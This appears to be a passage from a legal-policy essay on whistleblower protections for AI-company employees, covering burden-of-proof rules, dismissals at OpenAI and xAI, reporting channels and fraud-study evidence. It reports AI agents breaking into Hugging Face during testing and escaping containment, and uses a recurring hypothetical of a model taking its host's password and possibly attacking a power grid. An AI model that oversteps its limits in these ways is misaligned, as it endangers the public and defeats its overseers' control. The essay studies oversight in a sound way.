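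A federal trial court used the method the Supreme Court set out for job discrimination in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee first presents enough evidence to suggest a link. The employer must then state a lawful reason for its action but doesn't have to prove it. Finally, the employee must prove that the stated reason is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. Lawson lost because he couldn't show that PPG's complaints about his performance were false.

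In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that the trial court had used the wrong test. Labor Code § 1102.6, which the legislature added in 2003, requires the employee to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) only that the protected activity was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for "legitimate, independent reasons". Lawson could therefore win even if his performance really was poor. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

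Federal law has a similar test for employees who report securities fraud. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. Soon afterwards, the supervisor gave him a strong performance review but recommended removing him from the payroll. UBS fired him in February 2012, citing the state of its business.

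A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove the bank intended to retaliate. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, but not that her employer bore her ill will. A manager who removes an engineer because her safety memos slow a launch is liable even if he has no hostility toward her.

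In February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired Murray, the same appeals court threw out the verdict again and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect" the decision in any way. Two of the three appeals judges thought this let the jury find for Murray without deciding whether his reports had actually affected the decision.

| Law | What the employee must prove about the cause | What the employer must prove |
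|---|---|---|
| Title VII, the main federal job-discrimination law (retaliation claims) | The employer would not have acted but for her complaint | Nothing, but it has to state a reason |
| California § 1102.5 and SB 53 | Her report was a contributing factor | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act; the Grassley bill borrows its procedure from the same aviation statute | Her report was a contributing factor | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
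| EU whistleblowing directive | Nothing beyond the report and a detriment | That it had duly justified grounds |

Clear and convincing evidence shows that a fact is highly probable, which is a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose jurors are sure that the engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, but think there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her without it. She loses under Title VII's rule, because the report probably did not make the difference, but wins under § 1102.6, because 60% is not highly probable. If the jurors put the chance at 95%, she loses under both rules.

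New York's section 740 has no contributing-factor clause, and courts have generally handled claims under it much like ordinary retaliation claims. The law protects an engineer who reports a wider range of dangers than California's does, but she may find it harder to prove that she lost her job because of her report.

### Pretext, and why it is not enough

An employee in California no longer has to prove pretext, but it is still some of her best evidence, because a company that gives a false reason is probably hiding the real one. Her lawyer will look for a dismissal soon after the report, a changing explanation, missing paperwork, and colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what the company says it fired her for. Since 2024, a court can also presume retaliation under Labor Code § 98.6 if the employer acted within 90 days of conduct that § 1102.5 protects, though the employer can rebut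 the presumption.

Showing that an employer's stated reason for a firing was a pretext does little to prove retaliation unless the employee made a protected disclosure. An at-will employer may lie about why it fired someone, as long as the real reason is lawful. Commentators on AI dismissals often consider whether the company's explanation is believable without first asking whether the employee's disclosure was protected.

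OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI's defences against child-exploitation material were too weak and that it could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

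SB 53 had been in force for only a few days or weeks, and it would not have helped her anyway because erotic content is not a catastrophic risk. To use § 1102.5, she would have to show that she told someone with authority about a suspected breach of law. Objecting to a legal product would not qualify, but warning that the product would generate illegal images of children might, depending largely on what she wrote and to whom.

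If Beiermeister got past that step, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A colleague's complaint would help the company a lot if it was made before she criticised the product, but would look more suspicious if it surfaced afterwards. The complaint would not necessarily have to be true, since a company that sincerely believed it might have dismissed her for it. Neither side's evidence is public, nor is any suit by Beiermeister.

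### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the accusation of leaking

An employee who reports a hazard usually has to disclose confidential information. Her employer can then accuse her of leaking and cite the report itself as the reason for firing her.

The word "independent" in § 1102.6 limits this tactic. If the engineer sends one log to the Attorney General as evidence of a violation, and the company fires her for sending a log outside the company, its reason is not independent of her report. The company has a better defence if she also sent the log to a friend at a rival laboratory or copied a thousand unrelated files. It may also rely on the exception in § 1102.5 for employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

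A company can look for such a reason even after firing her. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper learned during a former employee's discrimination lawsuit that she had copied confidential financial records. The Supreme Court let her claim continue, but said that someone in her position should generally not get her job back, and that back pay should normally stop on the date the employer discovered the misconduct. An engineer who takes documents to protect herself may therefore reduce what she can recover.

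OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that after a security incident in 2023, he had sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for the memo and later told him it was a major reason the company was firing him rather than warning him again.

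The alleged leak was a document about the safety and security measures that future AI would need. Aschenbrenner said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He said the confidential part the company identified was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

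He sent the memo inside the company, so it went to the right people under § 1102.5. Its subject is a problem because in 2024 he would have had to name a law that was broken, and poor security against spies does not obviously break one. His memo fits the Grassley bill almost exactly, since the bill would protect internal reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

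If such a law had covered the memo, the burden of proof could have decided the case. He would first have to prove only that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and he says OpenAI told him it did. OpenAI would then have to show it was highly probable that it would have fired him for sharing the document even without the memo. That would be difficult if colleagues had shared similar documents and kept their jobs, and much easier if the company could show that it had fired others for similar disclosures. In an ordinary retaliation claim, he would have to prove that he would not have been fired without the memo, and OpenAI could readily respond that it fired him for the leak.

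### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim's dispute is the only one of these known to have reached a court. Kim, an engineer who joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes his claims. Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

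These are allegations in a complaint, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. No later filing or ruling in the case has become public.

SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim's dismissal, and California statutes do not normally apply to earlier events, so he has to rely on older state law for his claims of retaliation and wrongful discharge against the companies. That law requires a link to illegality, which probably explains why Kim alleges in the complaint that he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

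xAI can answer that a prediction of future lawbreaking does not disclose a violation, and that Kim simply disagreed with Ba about priorities. His best reply may be the discrimination claim. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* lists discriminatory bias in Grok among the concerns he raised, and laws against discrimination already existed in 2025. If he told Ba that a product already in use was treating people unlawfully, he would be describing a present violation. A warning about weapons is more alarming, but it is harder to match to a law that xAI was breaking.

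Kim has less trouble with the next steps. He says he complained to his own supervisor, who then fired him, so there is no doubt that the supervisor knew. The timing helps him too, if he can prove it. But he says xAI promoted him to a key leadership position months after he joined. The company could point out that it kept him on through many complaints. Kim could answer that a presentation to the leadership threatened Ba more than private objections did.

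An employee who sues in California for both retaliation and wrongful discharge must meet two different standards. If the retaliation claim rests on Labor Code § 1102.5, the employee must show that the protected conduct was a contributing factor in the dismissal. For wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, the jury decides whether that conduct was a substantial motivating reason, which is harder to prove. A jury that finds the employee's complaints played a small part in the dismissal could therefore accept the first claim and reject the second.

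If Ba had fired Kim in January 2026 instead, Kim might have avoided much of the argument about illegality. LawAI has counted xAI as a frontier developer, and someone responsible for guardrails on Grok has a good case for being a covered employee. Kim could then have relied on a report that Grok gave expert-level help with weapons, even if no law forbade such help. He would still have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and evidence of Grok's answers would have mattered more than a general warning about priorities.

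### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it let them go "after a thorough investigation" that found breaches of its policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

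The researchers each describe a different reason. The fullest account of both sides is in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), though the researchers did not respond to NPR's interview requests and it relied on what they had posted online:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and the reason is a pretext |
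| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

According to Koch, Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI has not published the evidence.

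OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after checking their personal phones and seeing that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically, according to an account in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the leak OpenAI suspected involved model designs. Bloomberg, which Nolan cites, reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

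A court would first ask what protected disclosure each researcher had made, although much of the public argument has been about whether OpenAI's reasons for firing them are true. Contact with METR or Redwood is not by itself a protected disclosure, because neither SB 53 nor § 1102.5 lists outside evaluators as recipients. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan reports that Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

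If the researchers shared nothing confidential, OpenAI may have fired them unfairly, but that alone is not whistleblower retaliation. If they shared evidence of a grave hazard with an evaluator, the law does not recognise evaluators as protected recipients. OpenAI's permission to talk to METR would make its stated reason for the firing look more like a pretext, but it would not make METR a protected recipient.

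The researchers might have a claim based on something they said inside the company. Section 1102.5 covers reports that are part of an employee's normal duties, so an investigator who told a superior that OpenAI had broken the law over the break-in could qualify. Under SB 53, an internal warning of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger could also count, even if no law was broken. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, but their public statements, as NPR and ABC News describe them, do not identify a particular report of either kind. A lawyer would want the date and text of such a report before drafting a complaint.

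If Korbak had such an email, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. Its case would be weaker if, as he says, it put nothing in writing. Evidence that other staff used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs would also weaken it. OpenAI could cite its investigation, the earlier breaches it alleges, and a general need for tighter security. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which may make strict enforcement look less like an excuse.

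The missing messages would also hurt whichever side had to prove their contents, which is the employer once the employee has shown that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. But if OpenAI persuaded a court that someone had deleted messages to keep them out of an expected lawsuit, the court could hold the deletion against that person.

In a letter dated 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. Constantin reports that the letter also describes two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to meet the release schedule. If OpenAI had fired either employee for the warning, the dispute would have been about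 what law or danger the warning concerned, because the law recognises executives as recipients.

No suit by the three researchers has become public. They may lack a qualifying disclosure, not want their jobs back, or still be preparing a case.

### Arbitration, delay and the value of lost shares

An employer can try to keep even a strong claim away from a jury if the employee signed an arbitration agreement. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*, a federal appeals court let eight former SpaceX employees sue in court over their dismissals. Those employees had complained about sexually charged posts by Musk, and Congress has exempted sexual harassment disputes from forced arbitration. It has made no similar exemption for AI safety disputes, so if Kim signed an arbitration agreement with xAI, he would need another ground for avoiding arbitration.

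Time also favours the employer, which usually has the money to wait. Lawson waited more than four years after his dismissal just to learn which test applied to his case. In California, employees generally have three years to sue under § 1102.5 and two for wrongful discharge, so a lack of lawsuits in the first few months is weak evidence that no one has a case. Under these deadlines, Aschenbrenner probably lost any wrongful discharge claim in April 2026 and has until April 2027 to sue under § 1102.5, if he has a claim and did not sign it away.

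Unvested shares in a private company are harder to value than salary. Suppose the engineer loses 10,000 shares that would have vested over the next three years. Employees were last able to sell their shares at $150 each, so she claims $1.5 million. Her employer will argue that she might have left before they vested, that the price may fall, and that she couldn't have sold them freely. If the price has tripled by trial, she will ask for $4.5 million, and the company will say that she is relying on hindsight. If the company is publicly listed, the court can use the market price, but it must still estimate how long she would have stayed.

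When a court calculates a fired engineer's lost pay, it will usually subtract what she earned, or could reasonably have earned, in a comparable new job. AI researchers are in great demand, so if a rival hires her at once, she may recover very little, even if the dismissal was plainly illegal. If other companies avoid her because of her report, her losses are much larger, but she has to prove why they turned her down.

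These problems raise the earlier estimate of what reporting costs an employee. Suppose the $2 million at stake consists of the $1.5 million in shares and $500,000 in pay. She has a 60% chance of winning, the court credits her with half the shares' value, and the money arrives after five years. Discounted at 5% a year, and ignoring legal costs and any interest the court adds, the award is worth about $588,000 to her when she decides whether to report. She can expect to recover 29% of her loss, compared with 60% in the earlier example. With the same 30% chance of retaliation, her expected cost of reporting rises from $240,000 to about $424,000.

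## Where a report can go and what the recipient can do

A report does little to stop concealment if the person who receives it can't check it or can't act on it. Suppose the San Francisco engineer has a log in which a model obtains its host machine's password, and test scores suggesting that the model could attack a power grid if it escaped. The recipient would have to understand the log and get the related records she couldn't copy in order to check her report, and would need the power to stop Monday's test in order to act on it.

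### Company hotlines and boards

Her own company can do all of this within an hour. But her managers may already know about the hazard and prefer to say nothing, so an internal channel helps only if it bypasses them.

OpenAI published its policy on such reports in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees and contractors, who can report anonymously through a hotline run by the compliance team. The team may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee.

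The policy treats reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, which the policy says is not a formal investigation. This check suits cases where a warning has not reached those decision makers, as OpenAI says happened with the message-board alert in June. It does much less when executives understand a hazard and have decided to accept it, because the right people have already made the decision.

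The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version meets eight of them at least partly. The policy still has no appeal process and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and it doesn't mention the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them into the policy. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable when staff work at will.

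Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the executive in charge of that policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns, but the anonymous channel is specifically for breaches of the scaling policy, so an engineer may have to give her name to report a danger that policy doesn't address.

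Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by late January 2026. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had one but kept it private. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded the companies' governance for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

| Company | Published policy | Who handles a safety report | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partial, since December 2025 | A senior executive | B |
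| OpenAI | Full, since October 2024 | The compliance team | C |
| Google DeepMind | None by January 2026 | Not public | C- |
| Meta | None by January 2026 | Not public | D+ |
| xAI | None by January 2026 | Not public | F |

Three of the four indicators behind the grade concern whistleblowing, including each company's track record, and the fourth concerns company structure. The inclusion of track record may explain why Anthropic gets a higher grade than OpenAI even though its public policy is less complete. The index calls the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but finds that the company undermines it by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company.

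These grades don't show whether the hotlines work. When Anthropic published its policy, AIWI knew of no AI company that published how many reports it received and what happened to them. Few companies even promise an independent check on their managers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. The scores measure what the documents promise, so a company with a good audit team would also get zero if its framework didn't mention the team.

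AIWI also cites SEC figures that should make an employee cautious about reporting internally first. Whistleblowers had done so in 75% of successful cases in 2021, but in 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they only suggest a difference in risk. If they described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the agency. Some difference is plausible because a manager can hardly retaliate for a report he doesn't know about.

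### Anonymity when few people know

OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, but an engineer's manager may be able to identify her without it. If 20 people could have written the report, he starts by giving each a 5% chance. If only four of them have opened a log that the report describes, each of those four has a 25% chance. If the engineer objected to the test in last week's meeting, and he thinks this makes her ten times as likely as each of the other three to have written the report, her chance is about 77%.

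A whistleblower could leave out details that identify her, but those are usually the ones that let someone verify the report. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. According to LawAI, a company makes whistleblowers easier to identify if it opens its reporting channel only to covered employees, because fewer people could have sent the report. OpenAI's policy does not restrict reporting in this way.

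An outside agency can hide its source better than a hotline can. It can ask for every sandbox log from that month instead of just the engineer's, or send the same request to several developers. This takes longer, which is a serious drawback if the next test is on Monday.

### California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services

The Attorney General can subpoena a company's records and sue it for breaking SB 53. But LawAI points out that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. SB 53 therefore protects a covered employee who tells him about a lawful danger, but it doesn't clearly let him act on the report. He could try the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair business practices as well as illegal ones, although using that law against a risky test would be novel.

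He can also ask the company about the danger, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers private ones. If the company denies that the model obtained the password, it has probably broken the law, and the engineer's log would help prove it. But the company can decline to answer an informal question without making a false statement, so he may need a subpoena.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports, but LawAI finds that it lacks clear powers to make them change anything. SB 53 also does not list it among the recipients to whom a covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law. The employee's account may therefore be in one office and the company's in another. Officials who compared the two could notice that an incident report was missing or misleading without any expertise in AI. Judging whether a sandbox is safe is much harder, and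 LawAI says both offices need specialist help with such questions.

Labor Code § 1102.7 requires officials to keep the identity of a caller to the Attorney General's hotline confidential during their initial review. LawAI's criticism that these outside channels lack any confidentiality requirement is therefore too pessimistic about the hotline. The protection is weaker after the initial review. SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, though it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

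Starting 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor yearly summaries of covered employees' reports. The summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality. They cover reports made under SB 53's new Labor Code sections, so a product engineer who reports a false safety claim under § 1102.5 might not be counted. A low number of reports could mean that companies are behaving well, that staff are afraid to report, or that staff are using another route.

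### Federal agencies and Congress

SB 53 doesn't specify which federal authorities may receive a report, and LawAI says that none has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A whistleblower therefore has to find an agency whose existing powers cover the conduct she is reporting, such as the FBI if someone has stolen a model's weights.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies without an AI statute because it enforces an older, general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The documents it sought reportedly concerned safety incidents and safeguards.

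If the engineer's company tells customers that its sandboxes contain every model, her log is evidence of deception. If the company has said nothing, the FTC would probably have to show that the practice is unfair, which requires that it cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. The FTC Act doesn't protect informants from retaliation, so the engineer would still rely on California law.

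The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff would probably understand her log better than most officials, but they can't order a company to stop a test, and their reliance on developers' cooperation could make them reluctant to pursue a tip. The Commerce Department has stronger powers through export controls, as it showed with Anthropic in June, but those restrict who gets a technology and are poorly suited to getting a sandbox repaired.

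A congressional committee can subpoena documents and question executives under oath, while an individual member can only ask. Koch cites a complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Members can make a hazard public themselves, and the Constitution protects what they say in debate. They may promise a source confidentiality, but keeping it depends on the discretion of the member and staff. OpenAI's policy names Congress among the authorities that employees may contact without telling the company, so they can cite the policy where SB 53 is unclear.

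### Outside evaluators and support groups

Evaluation groups such as METR have technical expertise that most public bodies lack, but they cannot compel a developer to do anything and normally see only what it agrees to show them. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord under which companies are to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so they give an evaluator no legal right to logs that a company withholds.

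LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators who report a danger or help an investigation. It also doesn't protect employees who take evidence to evaluators.

AIWI and similar groups help people decide where to take a report. AIWI connects insiders with lawyers who work for free and offers grants for legal defence. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a model that obtains a host password is dangerous when the machine is online. The experts could tell her that it is, but they couldn't confirm that the model had obtained one, because she couldn't show them the log.

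When AIWI campaigned for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, one developer sent the group a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information and Transformer. AIWI has not named the company.

### Why most public warnings are unprotected

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so a company can generally fire an employee for what she tells a newspaper. Whistleblower statutes could protect her, but most list the permitted recipients and leave out the press.

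Courts have taken those lists literally. Boeing fired two auditors after they told *The Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about problems with the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act should protect them because newspaper stories often prompt Congress or an agency to respond. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court disagreed and held that the law protects reports only to the recipients it names.

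There are exceptions. Federal employees can often go to the press. California bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which might protect an engineer who campaigns for an AI bill, but that rule would be much harder to use to defend publishing a log.

Under § 1102.5, an employee may also report a violation by testifying at a public body's hearing. New York's section 740 counts elected local bodies as public bodies and covers reports of dangers as well as violations. An employee who testifies in public can therefore inform the public while speaking to a recipient the law recognises.

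A journalist can't stop a test, but can compare several sources and put pressure on people who can. State shield laws help journalists refuse to name a source, but they don't stop the company from working out who opened the log.

### The Coxon and Robinson resignations

An employee who resigns can no longer be fired for speaking, but her confidentiality agreement usually still binds her. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

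The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's posts with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that development needed to slow down. The summer's break-ins had already alarmed people, so the posts were not the only cause, but few confidential reports to an agency could have drawn as much attention.

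On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council with Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. No subpoenaed document could confirm that forecast. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the four companies that testified could quantify the worst-case risk.

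The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). That invitation may be more useful than the forecasts. An engineer in New York who gives the Council a log showing a substantial and specific danger has a good claim to protection under section 740 if she has first told her supervisor or an exception applies.

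David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned with an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. He urged AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A week later he told NPR that the company's culture was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

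His main example, OpenAI's failure to contain its agents during testing, was already public. Someone who wrote 12 safety reports would also know what the drafts contained and what managers asked to change, but a confidentiality agreement would normally cover that. There is no public evidence that anyone removed a bad result. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers. Both the criticism and the reply are general, and most of the records that could settle the matter belong to OpenAI.

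### Should the law protect public disclosure?

The main argument against protecting public disclosure is that it can't be undone, which matters most for details such as the pathogen prompt. An employee may also be wrong, and an agency can find the mistake before it damages the company. Transformer reports that executives fear staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on similar grounds. Their argument is much weaker against laws that protect only reports to officials.

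The argument for protecting disclosures to the press is that officials may do nothing with a report. OpenAI began releasing former staff from its nondisparagement terms six days after Vox revealed them, while the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC has led to no public enforcement action in more than two years.

A case from aviation shows both the benefit and the risk of going to the press. In 2003, soon after a warning about hijackings, federal air marshal Robert MacLean learned that the government was removing marshals from overnight flights out of Las Vegas to save money. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, and when neither complaint changed the plan, he told a reporter. The agency reversed its decision within 24 hours of the story. If it hadn't, the story would have told hijackers which flights had no marshals. The agency later fired MacLean, but the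 Supreme Court ruled in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that he could claim whistleblower protection because no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure.

The EU directive tries to keep the benefit of public disclosure and reduce the risk by generally requiring people to report to an authority first. The authority then has three months to respond, which can be too long for AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, began breaking into Hugging Face two weeks after the June alert. A similar American rule would therefore need an emergency exception like the directive's.

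Legislators who find that too risky could start by protecting an employee who says publicly that she has reported a danger and names the company and the agency, but gives no other details. Current law doesn't clearly protect even that. She would give up her anonymity, and an innocent company might be embarrassed, but she would reveal nothing that an attacker could use. Journalists and legislators could then ask the agency what it had done about her report.

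## Evidence from other industries on protections and rewards

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to measure whether its whistleblower sections change what AI developers hide. The best evidence comes from accounting and health care fraud, where researchers have many more cases to compare. A law can win a fired engineer her lost pay, but it reduces concealment only if it also brings more reports or makes firms hide less because they expect reports. Cash rewards probably reduce concealment. SB 53 and the Grassley bill offer protection without rewards, and there is much less evidence that protection alone does so.

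### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that looked frivolous, such as suits that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud. Whoever did so was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with starting that scandal.

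In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, although detecting fraud is much closer to their job. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee alleged that the company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties.

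The sample contains only frauds that were discovered, so it leaves out any that employees kept quiet about and nobody else found. The study therefore shows who exposes fraud when somebody does, but not how often employees stay silent.

### Rewards in health care and protection after Enron

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue the company on the government's behalf. She files the complaint under seal, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the suit. If the government recovers money, she receives between 15% and 30% of it. Health care companies are frequent targets because the government pays so many of their bills. KFF Health News' *Whistle-Blower Lawsuits Helped Recover At Least $9.3B From Health Care Providers* describes an older analysis in which whistleblowers started 90% of the department's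 health care fraud cases.

Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where rewards were often available, with all other industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in the other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for how heavily the government regulates an industry and how many layers of management its firms have. Frivolous suits were also less common in health care, so rewards do not seem to have caused a large increase in bad claims. Three rewards in the sample had already been settled, at $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

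The comparison is based on few people, since only 27 employees in the whole sample exposed a fraud. Health care fraud may also be easier for staff to notice because many of them handle billing. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain without the financial rewards.

The same data allow a rough test of protection without rewards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act began protecting whistleblowers in July 2002 but did not reward them. Employees revealed 18% of the exposed frauds before then and 13% afterwards, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new protection had encouraged anyone to report.

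The fall itself means little, though. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which pushed down everyone else's share. That rise followed new rules that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. Among the frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share went from about 19% to about 17%, hardly a change in a sample this small. The data also end in 2004, when many employees may not have heard of the new law. The data are compatible with protection having no effect or a modest one.

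### Whether firms commit less fraud

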